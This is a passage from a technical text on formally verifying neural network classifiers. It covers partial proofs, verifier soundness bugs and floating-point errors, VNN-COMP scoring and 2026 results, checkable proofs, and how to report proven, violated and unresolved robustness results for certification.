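The measured results were much better than these limits. For one two-input network, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to find that 78.50% of the region was safe. An exact count took 234 minutes and gave 79.1%. For an ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe took 26.9 seconds to find 2,462 safe boxes that filled 97.47% of the region. A million random samples gave an estimate that 99.25% of the region was safe. For another ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe marked the entire region as safe, and VeriNet, a conventional verifier, confirmed this.

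Without such a confirmation, a box marked safe isn't certified, because up to 0.5% of it may consist of counterexamples, which random sampling is poor at finding. The method is better suited to planning, where it can quickly find boxes that are probably safe and a sound verifier can then check each one.

### Stating a partial proof as a condition

Beyer and colleagues introduced conditional model checking as a general way to report unfinished work. A model checker explores a program's possible states to see whether any of them breaks a specification. A conditional model checker returns a condition Ψ under which the program meets its specification, instead of "safe", "unsafe" or "failed". If Ψ is "true", the proof is complete. If the checker finds an error or runs out of time or memory, Ψ describes the part of the program that it has shown to be free of errors.

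For label D on the five-label network, the result after two rounds of splitting would be:

*The network never predicts D if x₂ ≥ 0.5, or if x₂ ≥ 0.25 and x₁ ≤ 0.75.*

This lets a reader check whether a particular input is covered, which "69% proven" does not. A condition is better if it holds for more inputs. The best one here is x₁ < 3x₂ + 0.2, which holds for exactly the inputs where A beats D.

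The condition can also include assumptions that would otherwise go unstated. Many program analyses treat integers as unlimited, although integers in real programs overflow when they get too large. Beyer and colleagues add to Ψ the assumption that no overflow occurs. A neural network certificate could likewise include the assumption that arithmetic is exact.

A second tool can use the condition to check only what the first left open. Beyer and colleagues tried this on 24 programs with a fast but imprecise analysis and a precise but slow one. The fast analysis solved none of the programs and the slow one solved three. Running one after the other also solved three. When the slow analysis used the fast one's condition to skip the parts already covered, it solved 22, and the total time fell from 19,000 to 3,600 seconds. A label query could similarly be run on a fast verifier first, with only the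 unresolved boxes sent to a slower, more precise one.

Castaño, Braberman and colleagues (2016), in *Model Checker Execution Reports*, also want users to see where the search stopped. In one of their examples, a checker limited to three loop iterations has to test a function on an array of 20 numbers. It never gets past the loop that fills the array, so it never tests the function on an array of that size. Their reports therefore list both the behaviour that the checker has covered completely and the points beyond which it explored nothing. For Fairify's bank network, a report like this would separate the seven parts that the solver tried and failed to resolve from the 487 that it never reached. The seven probably need to be split into smaller parts or checked with a better method, but the solver may resolve many of the 487 once it reaches them.

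## Checking that the verifier's answer is right

Verifiers are large programs that contain bugs and make rounding errors. A false "proven" is the most damaging result, because the certificate then covers an input that violates the certified property.

A "violated" answer is easy to check by confirming that the counterexample lies in the region and running the network on it. A "proven" answer has no such test, because running the network on more inputs can refute it but never confirm it. Part of this difference may be unavoidable. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that if every true "proven" answer had a short proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal. Whether they are equal is an open question, and they may well not be.

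### A perfect score that was unsound

The usual check on a "proven" answer is to see whether another verifier can find a counterexample. If none can, a wrong answer may go unnoticed. The 2023 verification competition included a benchmark of vision transformers, which are image classifiers built like language models. Its designers had removed the images on which a strong gradient attack succeeded, and no participant could refute any of the remaining properties. One verifier, Marabou, reported a proof for all of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results were later found to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. Some of the properties may still be true, but Marabou's answers were not evidence for them.

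### Planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues therefore built a test with known answers. It has 26 small networks and 206 queries with a planted counterexample. Each network has only two labels, so every query concerns a single target label.

For each network, they chose ten random inputs and picked a point near a corner of the L-infinity region around each one. They trained the network to misclassify that point by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else in the region. These two aims conflict, and ordinary adversarial training, which uses only the newest attack on each input, produced no hidden counterexamples in the four settings they tested. Training on the attacks from the last 300 rounds solved this. They then ran PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, and a collection of other attacks, and kept only the planted points that every attack had missed. They also added 260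 ordinary queries so that developers can't assume every property is false.

The table converts their published percentages into counts.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
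| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh activations, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The last two don't support the vision transformers, so they faced 186 planted counterexamples.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed because of the same bug. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their average. Both verifiers compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When it moved by a different distance, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. On one network, both verifiers "proved" the same nine false properties, so their agreement meant nothing. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in its interaction with the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

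A verifier can also avoid false proofs by proving very little. PyRAT and both versions of Marabou proved none of the ordinary queries on the average-pooling networks. The benchmark also misses some serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues added a bug to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT that made them skip a random share of the subproblems in branch and bound. On the four networks they used, the first false proof appeared only when the verifiers skipped 38% to 45% of the subproblems, probably because a verifier with a milder bug still runs out of time on these queries instead of returning a false proof.

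### Exact arithmetic and the network that runs

Even a verifier without bugs may be wrong about the deployed classifier because, as noted earlier, most verifiers assume exact arithmetic and the deployed network rounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give two simple examples:

- 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision.
- In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is always 1.

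The second example matters because parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order on each run. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact scores, and practically sound if they contain the scores that the deployed program computes. They prove that interval arithmetic and its refinements can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. Running the verifier in higher precision doesn't help unless the deployed network uses that precision too. They also show that someone who controls the weights can build a network that behaves well in theory but badly in a particular deployment, and that all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to this.

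For networks nobody has tampered with, the effect seems tiny. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and whose code comes with a proof of correctness. It uses the Lipschitz test described earlier, which compares each margin with the most it can change within the radius. On three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates, where an input inside the certified radius is classified differently, but at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. In 16-bit arithmetic, those radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii people normally use for these classifiers, 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

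The result changed when Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors. The MNIST classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certified test images had a differently classified image within the usual radius. For CIFAR-10, the search found counterexamples to 7.9% of the certificates. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish these networks from the originals, so a certificate for weights from an untrusted source needs a separate bound on rounding error.

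Murray also shows how to bound how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the region. The method certifies an input only if the margin exceeds the Lipschitz limit plus this bound. The bound gives a sound value for the minimum margin δ suggested earlier as a precaution against ties. The check takes milliseconds per input and lost few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of those lost. It covers fully connected networks whose activation functions involve no rounding, such as ReLU. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier that applies it is ordinary Python code without such a proof.

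### Verifying the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues use the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), to show why this can matter. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

Their study also measured how often the verdicts were wrong. They knew the right answers because they had built the tasks around them, checked every possible 32-bit input, or confirmed counterexamples by running the code. Of all the runs, 11% gave a correct verdict, 3% gave a wrong one, and the rest gave no definite verdict, so about 22% of the definite verdicts were wrong.

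Most of the errors were false alarms. CBMC gave 121 among its 492 verdicts, Pinaka 82 among 197, and UAutomizer 12 among 48. Supplying explicit code for functions such as the exponential removed nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's errors on tasks that use those functions. False alarms are relatively harmless, since running the reported input exposes them. Only PeSCo gave false proofs, for ten of the 34 tasks it declared safe.

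The other four tools made no errors. One of them is ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop. But earlier versions of ESBMC had given up to 295 wrong verdicts on the same tasks, because of a bug that nobody noticed until the first edition of this benchmark appeared. The 2024 version gave none, the 2025 version gave ten, and the 2026 version gave none. A good test result therefore applies only to the version tested, so the certifier should repeat the test after every update.

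Counterexamples found in exact arithmetic usually carry over to the code. Manino and colleagues translated 208 violated properties from the verification competition into C programs and reproduced the violation in all but two.

### How the competition judges answers

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for a timeout or "unknown", and −150 for a wrong answer. If a verifier guesses and is right with probability p, it gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, so guessing raises its expected score only when p is above 93.75%. The organisers generally don't know the right answer. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample, or its answer counts as wrong.

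Rounding makes it hard to define a valid counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and not on another. They therefore scored the contest twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by up to 0.000001.

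| Verifier | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The additional errors are all "proven" answers that had counted as correct. For example, SobolBox's credited proofs fell by 382, from 1,122 to 740, and its wrong answers rose by the same number. Loosening a specification can make a true property false, so those 382 answers may have been correct under the original specification.

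Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the outputs also satisfy the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct and refutes any verifier that claimed a proof. If the outputs miss by at most 0.0001, the verifier still gets its 10 points, but the counterexample can't refute another verifier's claim. The rule is designed so that small numerical differences don't lose a verifier points or overturn a valid proof.

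Suppose the expected label scores 2.00000 and the target 1.99995 on the organisers' machine. A verifier that reports this input as a violation and one that claims a proof both receive full points. This contradiction is tolerable in a contest but not in a certification, where the query is unresolved unless a bound on the rounding error settles it for the deployed program.

### The 2026 results

The regular track had 3,373 queries. The table lists the verifiers by final rank.

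| Verifier | Solved | Violated | Proven | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 1,045 | 632 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
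| ACT | 1,558 | 759 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The last column counts false proofs together with invalid or missing counterexamples, which are much less dangerous. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The published totals don't show how many of NeuralSAT's 94 errors were false proofs.

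The "proven" column is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes any claimed proof that nobody refuted. SobolBox, for example, samples the region, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports "proven" if none of them breaks the property. The search may miss more extreme outputs, and the tool's developer calls these answers unsound. SobolBox still received credit for 204 proofs and had only two incorrect results.

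Vibecheck, which placed second, is largely the work of an AI system. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It solved 92% of the queries, compared with 94% for α,β-CROWN, and had no incorrect results. Most hand-written verifiers had a worse record, though, as with the other tools, some of Vibecheck's proofs could be wrong without anyone having refuted them. If new verifiers can be built this quickly, checking their answers makes more sense than relying on a tool's long history.

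Two of the 2026 benchmarks have known answers against which a verifier's results can be checked. One is a 60-query version of SoundnessBench. The other, SAT ReLU, turns 100 random logical formulas into networks. Half of the formulas have a solution, and a network has a counterexample exactly when its formula does, so the benchmark can expose both false proofs and false alarms. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using such known answers for scoring in future contests.

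### What a checkable proof contains

A verifier can also back up a "proven" answer with a proof that a separate, much simpler program checks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form, a tree that repeats the verifier's case splits. Each leaf holds a list of numbers showing that its case is impossible, and lemmas record any bounds the verifier derived.

Label C in the five-label network gives a small example. C can score at least as high as A only if h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 ≤ 0. The proof first records a lemma: x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂. It then splits on h₂:

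- If h₂ is inactive, the condition becomes x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 0. Adding −x₁ ≤ 0 and −x₂ ≤ 0 gives 0.5 ≤ 0, which is false.
- If h₂ is active, it becomes 2x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 0. Adding −x₂ ≤ 0 twice gives 0.5 ≤ 0 again.

Each leaf only needs to store how many times to use each inequality, which is (1, 1, 1) for the first leaf and (1, 0, 2) for the second. Finding such numbers may take a long search, but checking them takes only a few multiplications and additions. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable numbers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution.

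The checker confirms that the splits cover every case, that each lemma follows from a ReLU in the network, and that each leaf ends in a contradiction. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* notes that these checks require no division, which makes them less sensitive to rounding. If a rounding error led the verifier to report "proven" wrongly, the check fails at some leaf and the checker warns the user. That leaf can then go to a general-purpose solver, which typically uses more reliable arithmetic.

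### The cost of proofs and who offers them

The main drawback of proofs is their size. A proof needs a leaf for every case the verifier ruled out, so it can grow exponentially, as the search can. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that storing the whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. Label-by-label certification also needs a proof for each excluded label, unless one joint query covers them all.

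One version of Marabou produces proofs for networks with ReLUs and some similar activation functions. It comes with its own checker, but according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the result is only as reliable as that checker. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) therefore presents a second checker, written in a language that lets its developers prove the checker itself correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this checker as the first of its kind and explains that nobody does the same for a whole verifier because mature verifiers are so complex that a direct proof is close to infeasible.

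More recent work tries to make proofs available from other verifiers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a common proof format for any solver, with exact fractions instead of rounded decimals, so users don't have to trust the solver. NeuralSAT's developers have also published on generating and checking proofs. *PICID* (2025) also uses proofs during the search, to learn rules that help the verifier skip other cases. The competition doesn't yet require proofs, but its organisers named this as a long-term goal in 2025 and 2026.

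Checking a proof doesn't catch every error. In the Imandra format, the proof starts from a system of equations and bounds, not from the network file. If the verifier mistranslates a pooling layer into those equations, the checker may accept a valid proof about the wrong network. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't replace a bound on rounding error.

### Checks a certifier can run now

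If a verifier doesn't produce proofs, the certifier can still test its answers, for example by repeating the queries with a second verifier, starting with the labels that have the highest cost in the matrix. The two verifiers should share as little code as possible. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are a poor pair because both have relied on auto_LiRPA, which SuperSimple also uses. PyRAT computes its bounds differently, and its developers say that it accounts for floating-point error when it runs on an ordinary processor. Several verifiers also depend on Gurobi, so we should check for shared solvers. If the second verifier times out, we have no more reason to trust the first answer than before.

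Before certification begins, we should also test the verifier on queries with known answers. SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU are public sets of such queries, but they may not contain the kinds of layer in the network we want to certify, so we can make additional tests from that network. If a region contains an input that the network is known to misclassify as the target label, the verifier must never return "proven" for that label. The verifier's initial attack has to be turned off for this test, or it may find the counterexample before the proof code runs.

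Some of these tests should be close to the boundary. In the five-label network, D comes closest to winning along the bottom edge of the square, where A's margin over D is 0.2 − x₁. If x₁ ranges from 0 to 0.19 and x₂ from 0 to 1, the lowest margin is 0.01 and the right answer is "proven". Extending the x₁ range to 0.21 reduces the lowest margin to −0.01, so the right answer becomes "violated".

We can also easily test the bounds by running the network on random inputs from the region and checking that every neuron's value lies within the range the verifier computed for it. ACT, one of the 2026 entrants, has a built-in check like this. Such a check would probably have exposed the pooling bug quickly, because wrong bounds on a layer tend to fail for ordinary inputs as well as for rare counterexamples.

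Finally, we should replay every counterexample on the deployed software, with the same hardware, numerical precision and input processing. If an image classifier accepts only 256 brightness levels per pixel, a counterexample with values between those levels can't reach it as an image file. We can round the pixels to nearby levels, check that the new image is still in the region, and run the network again. If the violation disappears, the original input still disproves a guarantee stated for all real-valued inputs, but not one limited to images the system can receive.

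For regions marked "proven", we can attack the deployed program, trying to make it output each excluded label in turn. The best starting points are the inputs where the verifier's lower bound on the margin is smallest, since a rounding error there is most likely to change the prediction. A successful attack shows that the proof doesn't hold for the deployed program, and every other proof from the same verifier then needs rechecking.

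## Writing up what was proven, partly proven and unresolved

A certification can produce thousands of query results, but most readers will see a single percentage. That percentage depends on how the certifier counts the queries that didn't finish. König (2025) points out in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that researchers have no agreed protocol for evaluating verifiers, which makes published results hard to compare. Certifiers therefore have to explain how they counted. One workable scheme records a result for each query and then for each region.

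### Results for queries and regions

| Query | Meaning | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | No input in the region breaks the guarantee | Pairwise or exclusion, the verifier and its version, the margin bound or proof file |
| Violated | An input in the region breaks it | That input, with all its scores on the deployed program |
| Unresolved | Neither of these | The reason, the time spent, and any part of the region already proven |

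| Region | Condition | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Violated | The classifier misclassifies at least one input | The labels it wrongly predicts, the labels still excluded, and the rest |
| Proven for all labels | Every wrong label is excluded | The weakest of the proofs |
| Partly proven by label | Some labels are excluded and the rest are unresolved | Both lists |
| Nothing established | Every label is unresolved | The reasons |

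Each region gets the first status in the table that applies, but the entry for a violated region should still list the excluded labels. For the five-label network, the entry would be "violated: D wins at (1, 0); B, C and E excluded".

If a pairwise query returns an input that the classifier assigns to a third label, the region is violated, but we still don't know whether the target label can be excluded. The claim doesn't cover a label that nobody queried, perhaps because its cost is zero. Even if a region with such a label is proven for all forbidden labels, we can't call it fully robust on that basis.

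A certificate based on random sampling should be marked as such and carry its error probability, and the totals should count any region that depends on one separately. If a proof covers only part of a region, the query stays unresolved, or violated if there is a counterexample elsewhere in the region. The entry then adds the condition under which the label is excluded, such as "excluded where x₂ ≥ 0.5" for label D. Counting this as a proven query, or as 0.69 of one, would mix areas with labels in a single total.

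### An invented run of 100 regions

Suppose a classifier distinguishes the five German traffic signs from the cost matrix. We take 100 correctly classified stop sign images and draw an L-infinity region of radius 0.03 around each. For each region, we send the verifier four exclusion queries, one per wrong label, each with a ten-minute limit.

Of the 400 queries, the verifier proves 330 and finds counterexamples for 25. The other 45 are unresolved because the verifier runs out of time on 36 and out of memory on 9. We replay the 25 counterexamples on the deployed program, and it misclassifies each one as the target label.

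| Status of the region | Regions | Queries proven | Queries violated | Queries unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven for all labels | 70 | 280 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly proven by label | 12 | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| Nothing established | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Violated | 15 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 330 | 25 | 45 |

The rows add up to the number of regions we started with. This is worth checking because DeepSafe's published results leave 4 of 40 clusters unexplained.

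Of the 100 regions, 70 are proven fully robust, 15 are violated, and the remaining 15 are unresolved. Between 70% and 85% of the regions are therefore fully robust. If the verifier's answers are correct, more computing time can narrow this range but not widen it. Only 30 of the 45 unresolved queries can help narrow it, because the other 15 are in regions already known to be violated. Resolving those 15 could still exclude more labels.

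Dropping the 15 open regions would give 70 out of 85, or 82%. This figure is inside the bracket, but it is right only if about 12 of the 15 open regions are robust, and we have no evidence for that. The regions a verifier can't finish are often the difficult ones, so we shouldn't expect them to be robust at the same rate as the others.

Dropping open regions can also make a worse run look better. With a limit of one minute per query, the verifier might prove only 45 regions and find violations in 5. The bracket would widen to between 45% and 95%, but the proven share of finished regions would rise to 90%.

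An extreme case in König's study is a set of 400 robustness queries for MNIST networks with max-pooling layers, which only one of the five CPU-based verifiers supported. That verifier proved five queries, found no counterexamples and left 395 open. Dropping the open queries would give a robustness of 100%. On the same networks, GPU-based verifiers proved 88 queries and found counterexamples for 40, so the true robustness is between 22% and 90%.

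The share of queries proven in the invented run, 330 out of 400 or 82.5%, is also misleading. It is close to 82% but measures something else. The 70 queries without a proof could be spread over 70 regions, leaving only 30 regions proven for all labels, or concentrated in 18 regions, leaving 82. The query share is the same in both cases.

The problem gets worse with more labels. A CIFAR-100 classifier has 99 wrong labels to check in each region. If one of them had a counterexample in every region and the other 98 were proven, about 99% of the queries would be proven, but no region would be robust.

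The bracket also describes only these 100 regions. If we drew the images at random from a much larger collection, we can extend the claim to that collection by allowing for sampling error at both ends of the bracket. With 95% confidence, roughly 60% to 91% of the regions around the collection's images are fully robust. We can't make this calculation if we picked the images by hand.

### The same run, label by label

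| Stop sign read as | Cost | Proven | Violated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | 0 | 75 | 11 | 14 |
| Danger | 0 | 79 | 10 | 11 |
| Limit 60 | 2 | 86 | 3 | 11 |
| Limit 120 | 2 | 90 | 1 | 9 |

Most of the violations are mistakes with zero cost in the matrix. Confusions with the two speed limits are the ones that could cause a serious accident, so a reader will want to know on how many regions both speed limits are excluded. The table doesn't show how much the 86 regions and the 90 regions overlap, so the number could be anywhere from 76 to 86. To find it, we have to count from the results for each region.

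Suppose the count is 84, and the four violations involving a speed limit occur in three regions. Then the classifier never labels a stop sign as a speed limit in 84% to 97% of the regions. This is a stronger result than the bracket for full robustness, and the 84 regions include 14 that aren't proven for all labels.

A summary of the run could read:

*On L-infinity regions of radius 0.03 around 100 correctly classified stop signs, the classifier is proven fully robust on 70, violated on 15 and undecided on 15, so between 70% and 85% are fully robust; both speed limits are excluded on 84 regions, and on 3 the classifier can read a stop sign as a speed limit.*

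### Brackets in published work

Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, use the same kind of bracket for "true robust accuracy", the share of test images on which a network is really robust. The share with a proof is a lower limit, and the share that survives a strong attack is an upper limit. To raise the lower limit, they try several incomplete verifiers on each image, starting with the one that needs the least computation, and accept a proof from any of them.

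Their two verifiers both replace the network's ReLUs with simpler constraints. The first uses linear programming (LP). The second uses semidefinite programming (SDP), which usually gives tighter bounds but took about 35 minutes per wrong label. These are the results for an MNIST network called Grad-NN, which has 500 hidden neurons:

| L-infinity radius | Proven by LP | Proven by SDP | Proven by either | Not broken by the attack |
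|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.20 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 72% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 42% |

At a radius of 0.15, the lower and upper limits are equal, so the true robust accuracy on these images is exactly 84%. Maleki and Adibi write the bracket with strict inequalities, which would rule out equal limits. At 0.25, the combined share equals the sum of the two verifiers' separate shares, so they must have proved robustness for entirely different images. Maleki and Adibi explain that the SDP solver often fails to converge. A report based on that solver alone would have given a bracket of 22% to 42% instead of 36% to 42%.

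Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. The introduction gives an upper limit of 48% for what appears to be the experiment at 0.25, but the results table implies 42%. For a second network, the paper repeats Grad-NN's SDP results at all four radii, including running times that match to a hundredth of a minute, which looks like a copying mistake. Another table gives the share of ten images of an 8 for which each wrong label is excluded, but the shares of 66.67%, 77.78% and 88.89% are ninths, so one image seems to be missing. Publishing counts alongside percentages would make such problems easier to find and correct.

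Readers can also use the counts to judge how much a result depends on the sample. Every percentage in the Grad-NN table is even, which is consistent with a sample of 50 images. With 50 images, the standard error of the 36% figure would be about 7 percentage points, more than the width of the bracket.

Maleki and Adibi also publish results for each wrong label on individual images. For one image of an 8 at a radius of 0.2, the SDP verifier excluded eight of the nine wrong labels but could not exclude the 2. The table marks the 2 as not robust, but an incomplete verifier's failure isn't a counterexample. Under the two-level scheme, the image is therefore partly proven by label, with the 2 unresolved unless an attack finds a misclassification. The table also gives the bounds. The guaranteed margin over the 3 is only about 0.0003, so that proof is a good candidate for a check with a second verifier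 or a bound on rounding errors.

### Timeouts and filtered test cases

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* leaves timeouts out of its percentages but states how many there were, so readers can recalculate the percentages with timeouts included. The researchers looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce the output of the whole. They found circuits by testing them on sample images, then used a verifier to check whether each circuit's output stayed close to the full network's everywhere in the regions around those images. Each case is a batch of three images.

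| Data | Cases | Timeouts | Published share robust | Bracket with timeouts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1 | 46.5% | 46% to 47% |
| German traffic signs | 129 | 2 | 27.6% | 27% to 29% |
| MNIST | 100 | 1 | 19.2% | 19% to 20% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 100 | 5 | 9.5% | 9% to 14% |

For aircraft taxiing, the published 9.5% means 9 robust cases out of the 95 that finished. If all five timeouts were robust, the total would be 14 out of 100. For the other three, leaving out the timeouts makes almost no difference. The paper's main conclusion, that circuits found by sampling often fail on nearby inputs, holds whether all or none of the timeouts are counted as robust.

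Researchers sometimes also exclude test cases before running the verifier. The same experiment used only images that the network classified correctly, or with a small error in the taxiing task, and König reports that the 2022 verification competition also excluded misclassified images. This is reasonable for testing verifiers, because a misclassified central image is already a counterexample and there is nothing left to verify. In a certification, however, the reported percentage then leaves out images the classifier gets wrong. Suppose we had drawn 110 stop signs for the invented run and discarded 10 because the classifier got them wrong. Between 70 and 85 of the 110 regions would be fully robust, which is 64% to 77% rather than 70% to 85%.

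The 2023 vision-transformer benchmark used a stronger filter, which removes every image on which an attack succeeds. If an attack had found all 15 violated regions in the invented run and we had removed them, we would report proofs for 70 of the remaining 85 regions. That is 82%, the same figure we got by dropping the open regions, but now the missing regions are the ones where the classifier is known to fail. A reader who sees "82% proven" can't tell which regions are missing unless the report lists the exclusions.

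### Whether unresolved should count as unsafe

An unresolved query should not count toward certification, since the target label is still possible. If the requirement is full robustness on at least 80% of the regions, the invented run fails because only 70% are proven fully robust, even though the true share could be 85%.

This rule sometimes rejects a safe classifier just because the verifier was too slow, which is a real drawback. But the applicant can try to fix this by buying more computing time, using another verifier or training a network that is easier to verify. If the certifier ignored unresolved queries instead, the applicant could improve the result by shortening the time limit.

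Not counting an unresolved query as verified is different from reporting it as violated. A violation calls for retraining or for a system that tolerates the mistake, while an unresolved query may only need a longer run. Labeling both "not robust" is also false for every unresolved region that is in fact robust.

Counting unresolved images as unsafe can rank two networks in the wrong order. At a radius of 0.1, Maleki and Adibi's LP verifier proved robustness for 42% of the images on Grad-NN and 82% on a network trained specifically for LP verification, which makes the second network look about twice as robust. But the SDP verifier proved 88% for Grad-NN, and the attack broke the second network on 12% of the images, so the second network's true robust accuracy is at most 88%. Grad-NN is therefore at least as robust. We can rank two networks on the same images with certainty only if the lower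 limit on one network's robust accuracy is at least as high as the upper limit on the other's.

When we compare verifiers, an unresolved query is a missing answer and doesn't show whether the network is safe. Accordingly, the competition gives no points for a timeout. Ladner and colleagues also define each problem as a network, a property and a time limit, and run the tools on machines of equal cost. A result such as "solved 90%" is meaningful only when the time limit and hardware are given with it.

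Proofs and counterexamples should have separate columns in such a comparison, because some verifiers are better at finding proofs and others at finding counterexamples. In König's comparison on 2,500 MNIST queries for ReLU networks, the GPU-based verifiers together proved 2,180 and found violations in 128, while the CPU-based ones proved 1,744 and found violations in 169. If all these answers are right, between 87.2% and 93.2% of the cases are robust, with the lower limit coming from the GPU-based verifiers' proofs and the upper limit from the CPU-based verifiers' violations. When verifiers contradicted each other, König appears to have counted the query as proven, because some of the tools don't return counterexamples by default. In a certification, such a query should stay unresolved until somebody finds out which verifier is wrong.

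### What standards and regulators ask for

Aviation has the most developed rules for using formal proofs as certification evidence. The main standard for conventional airborne software is DO-178C. Its 2011 formal methods supplement, DO-333, lets an applicant replace some tests with formal analysis if the applicant justifies that the method is sound and states its assumptions.

Other parts of the conventional process don't transfer well to neural networks. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains that testers normally measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, but tests of a neural network reach 100% too easily for this measure to reveal unintended behaviour. Testers also trace each piece of code back to a requirement, which is impossible for individual weights.

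In an April 2023 joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace concluded that formal methods can help show that a model is stable, robust and compliant with its intended behaviour, and linked these uses to objectives in EASA's draft guidance. They don't recommend particular tools, and they say that the methods need further development before they can handle large models. It makes sense for a label-by-label report to also state which certification objective each guarantee supports.

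Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe how they checked ForMuLA's example, a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment will last. Their requirements cover all inputs, but they verified them only around points in the test set and left to future work how well those points represent the rest. A report on such a run should state both the global requirement and the local regions checked, because the proofs apply only to those regions.

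Cofer suggests that simple networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs could eventually qualify even for the most safety-critical functions, if the applicant can justify the absence of unintended behaviour, for example with formal methods. Networks that process images can't yet meet this standard. A report should list violations next to proofs, because either alone can give the wrong impression of a network. In one of Cofer's examples, Marabou confirmed that a collision-avoidance network always turns the aircraft away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but also found that the network may not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

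Outside aviation, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It starts with the domain, which corresponds to the region, and then covers stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability properties. For each, it separates the property from the criterion for judging it. For example, full robustness is a stability property, and "proven on at least 80% of the regions" would be a criterion for judging it. A certifier should choose the criterion before seeing the results.

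The aviation rules for machine learning are unfinished. The main industry standard will be ED-324, also called ARP6983. In August 2025, its developers, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), aimed to publish it in June 2026. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), released that month, still lists it as under development.

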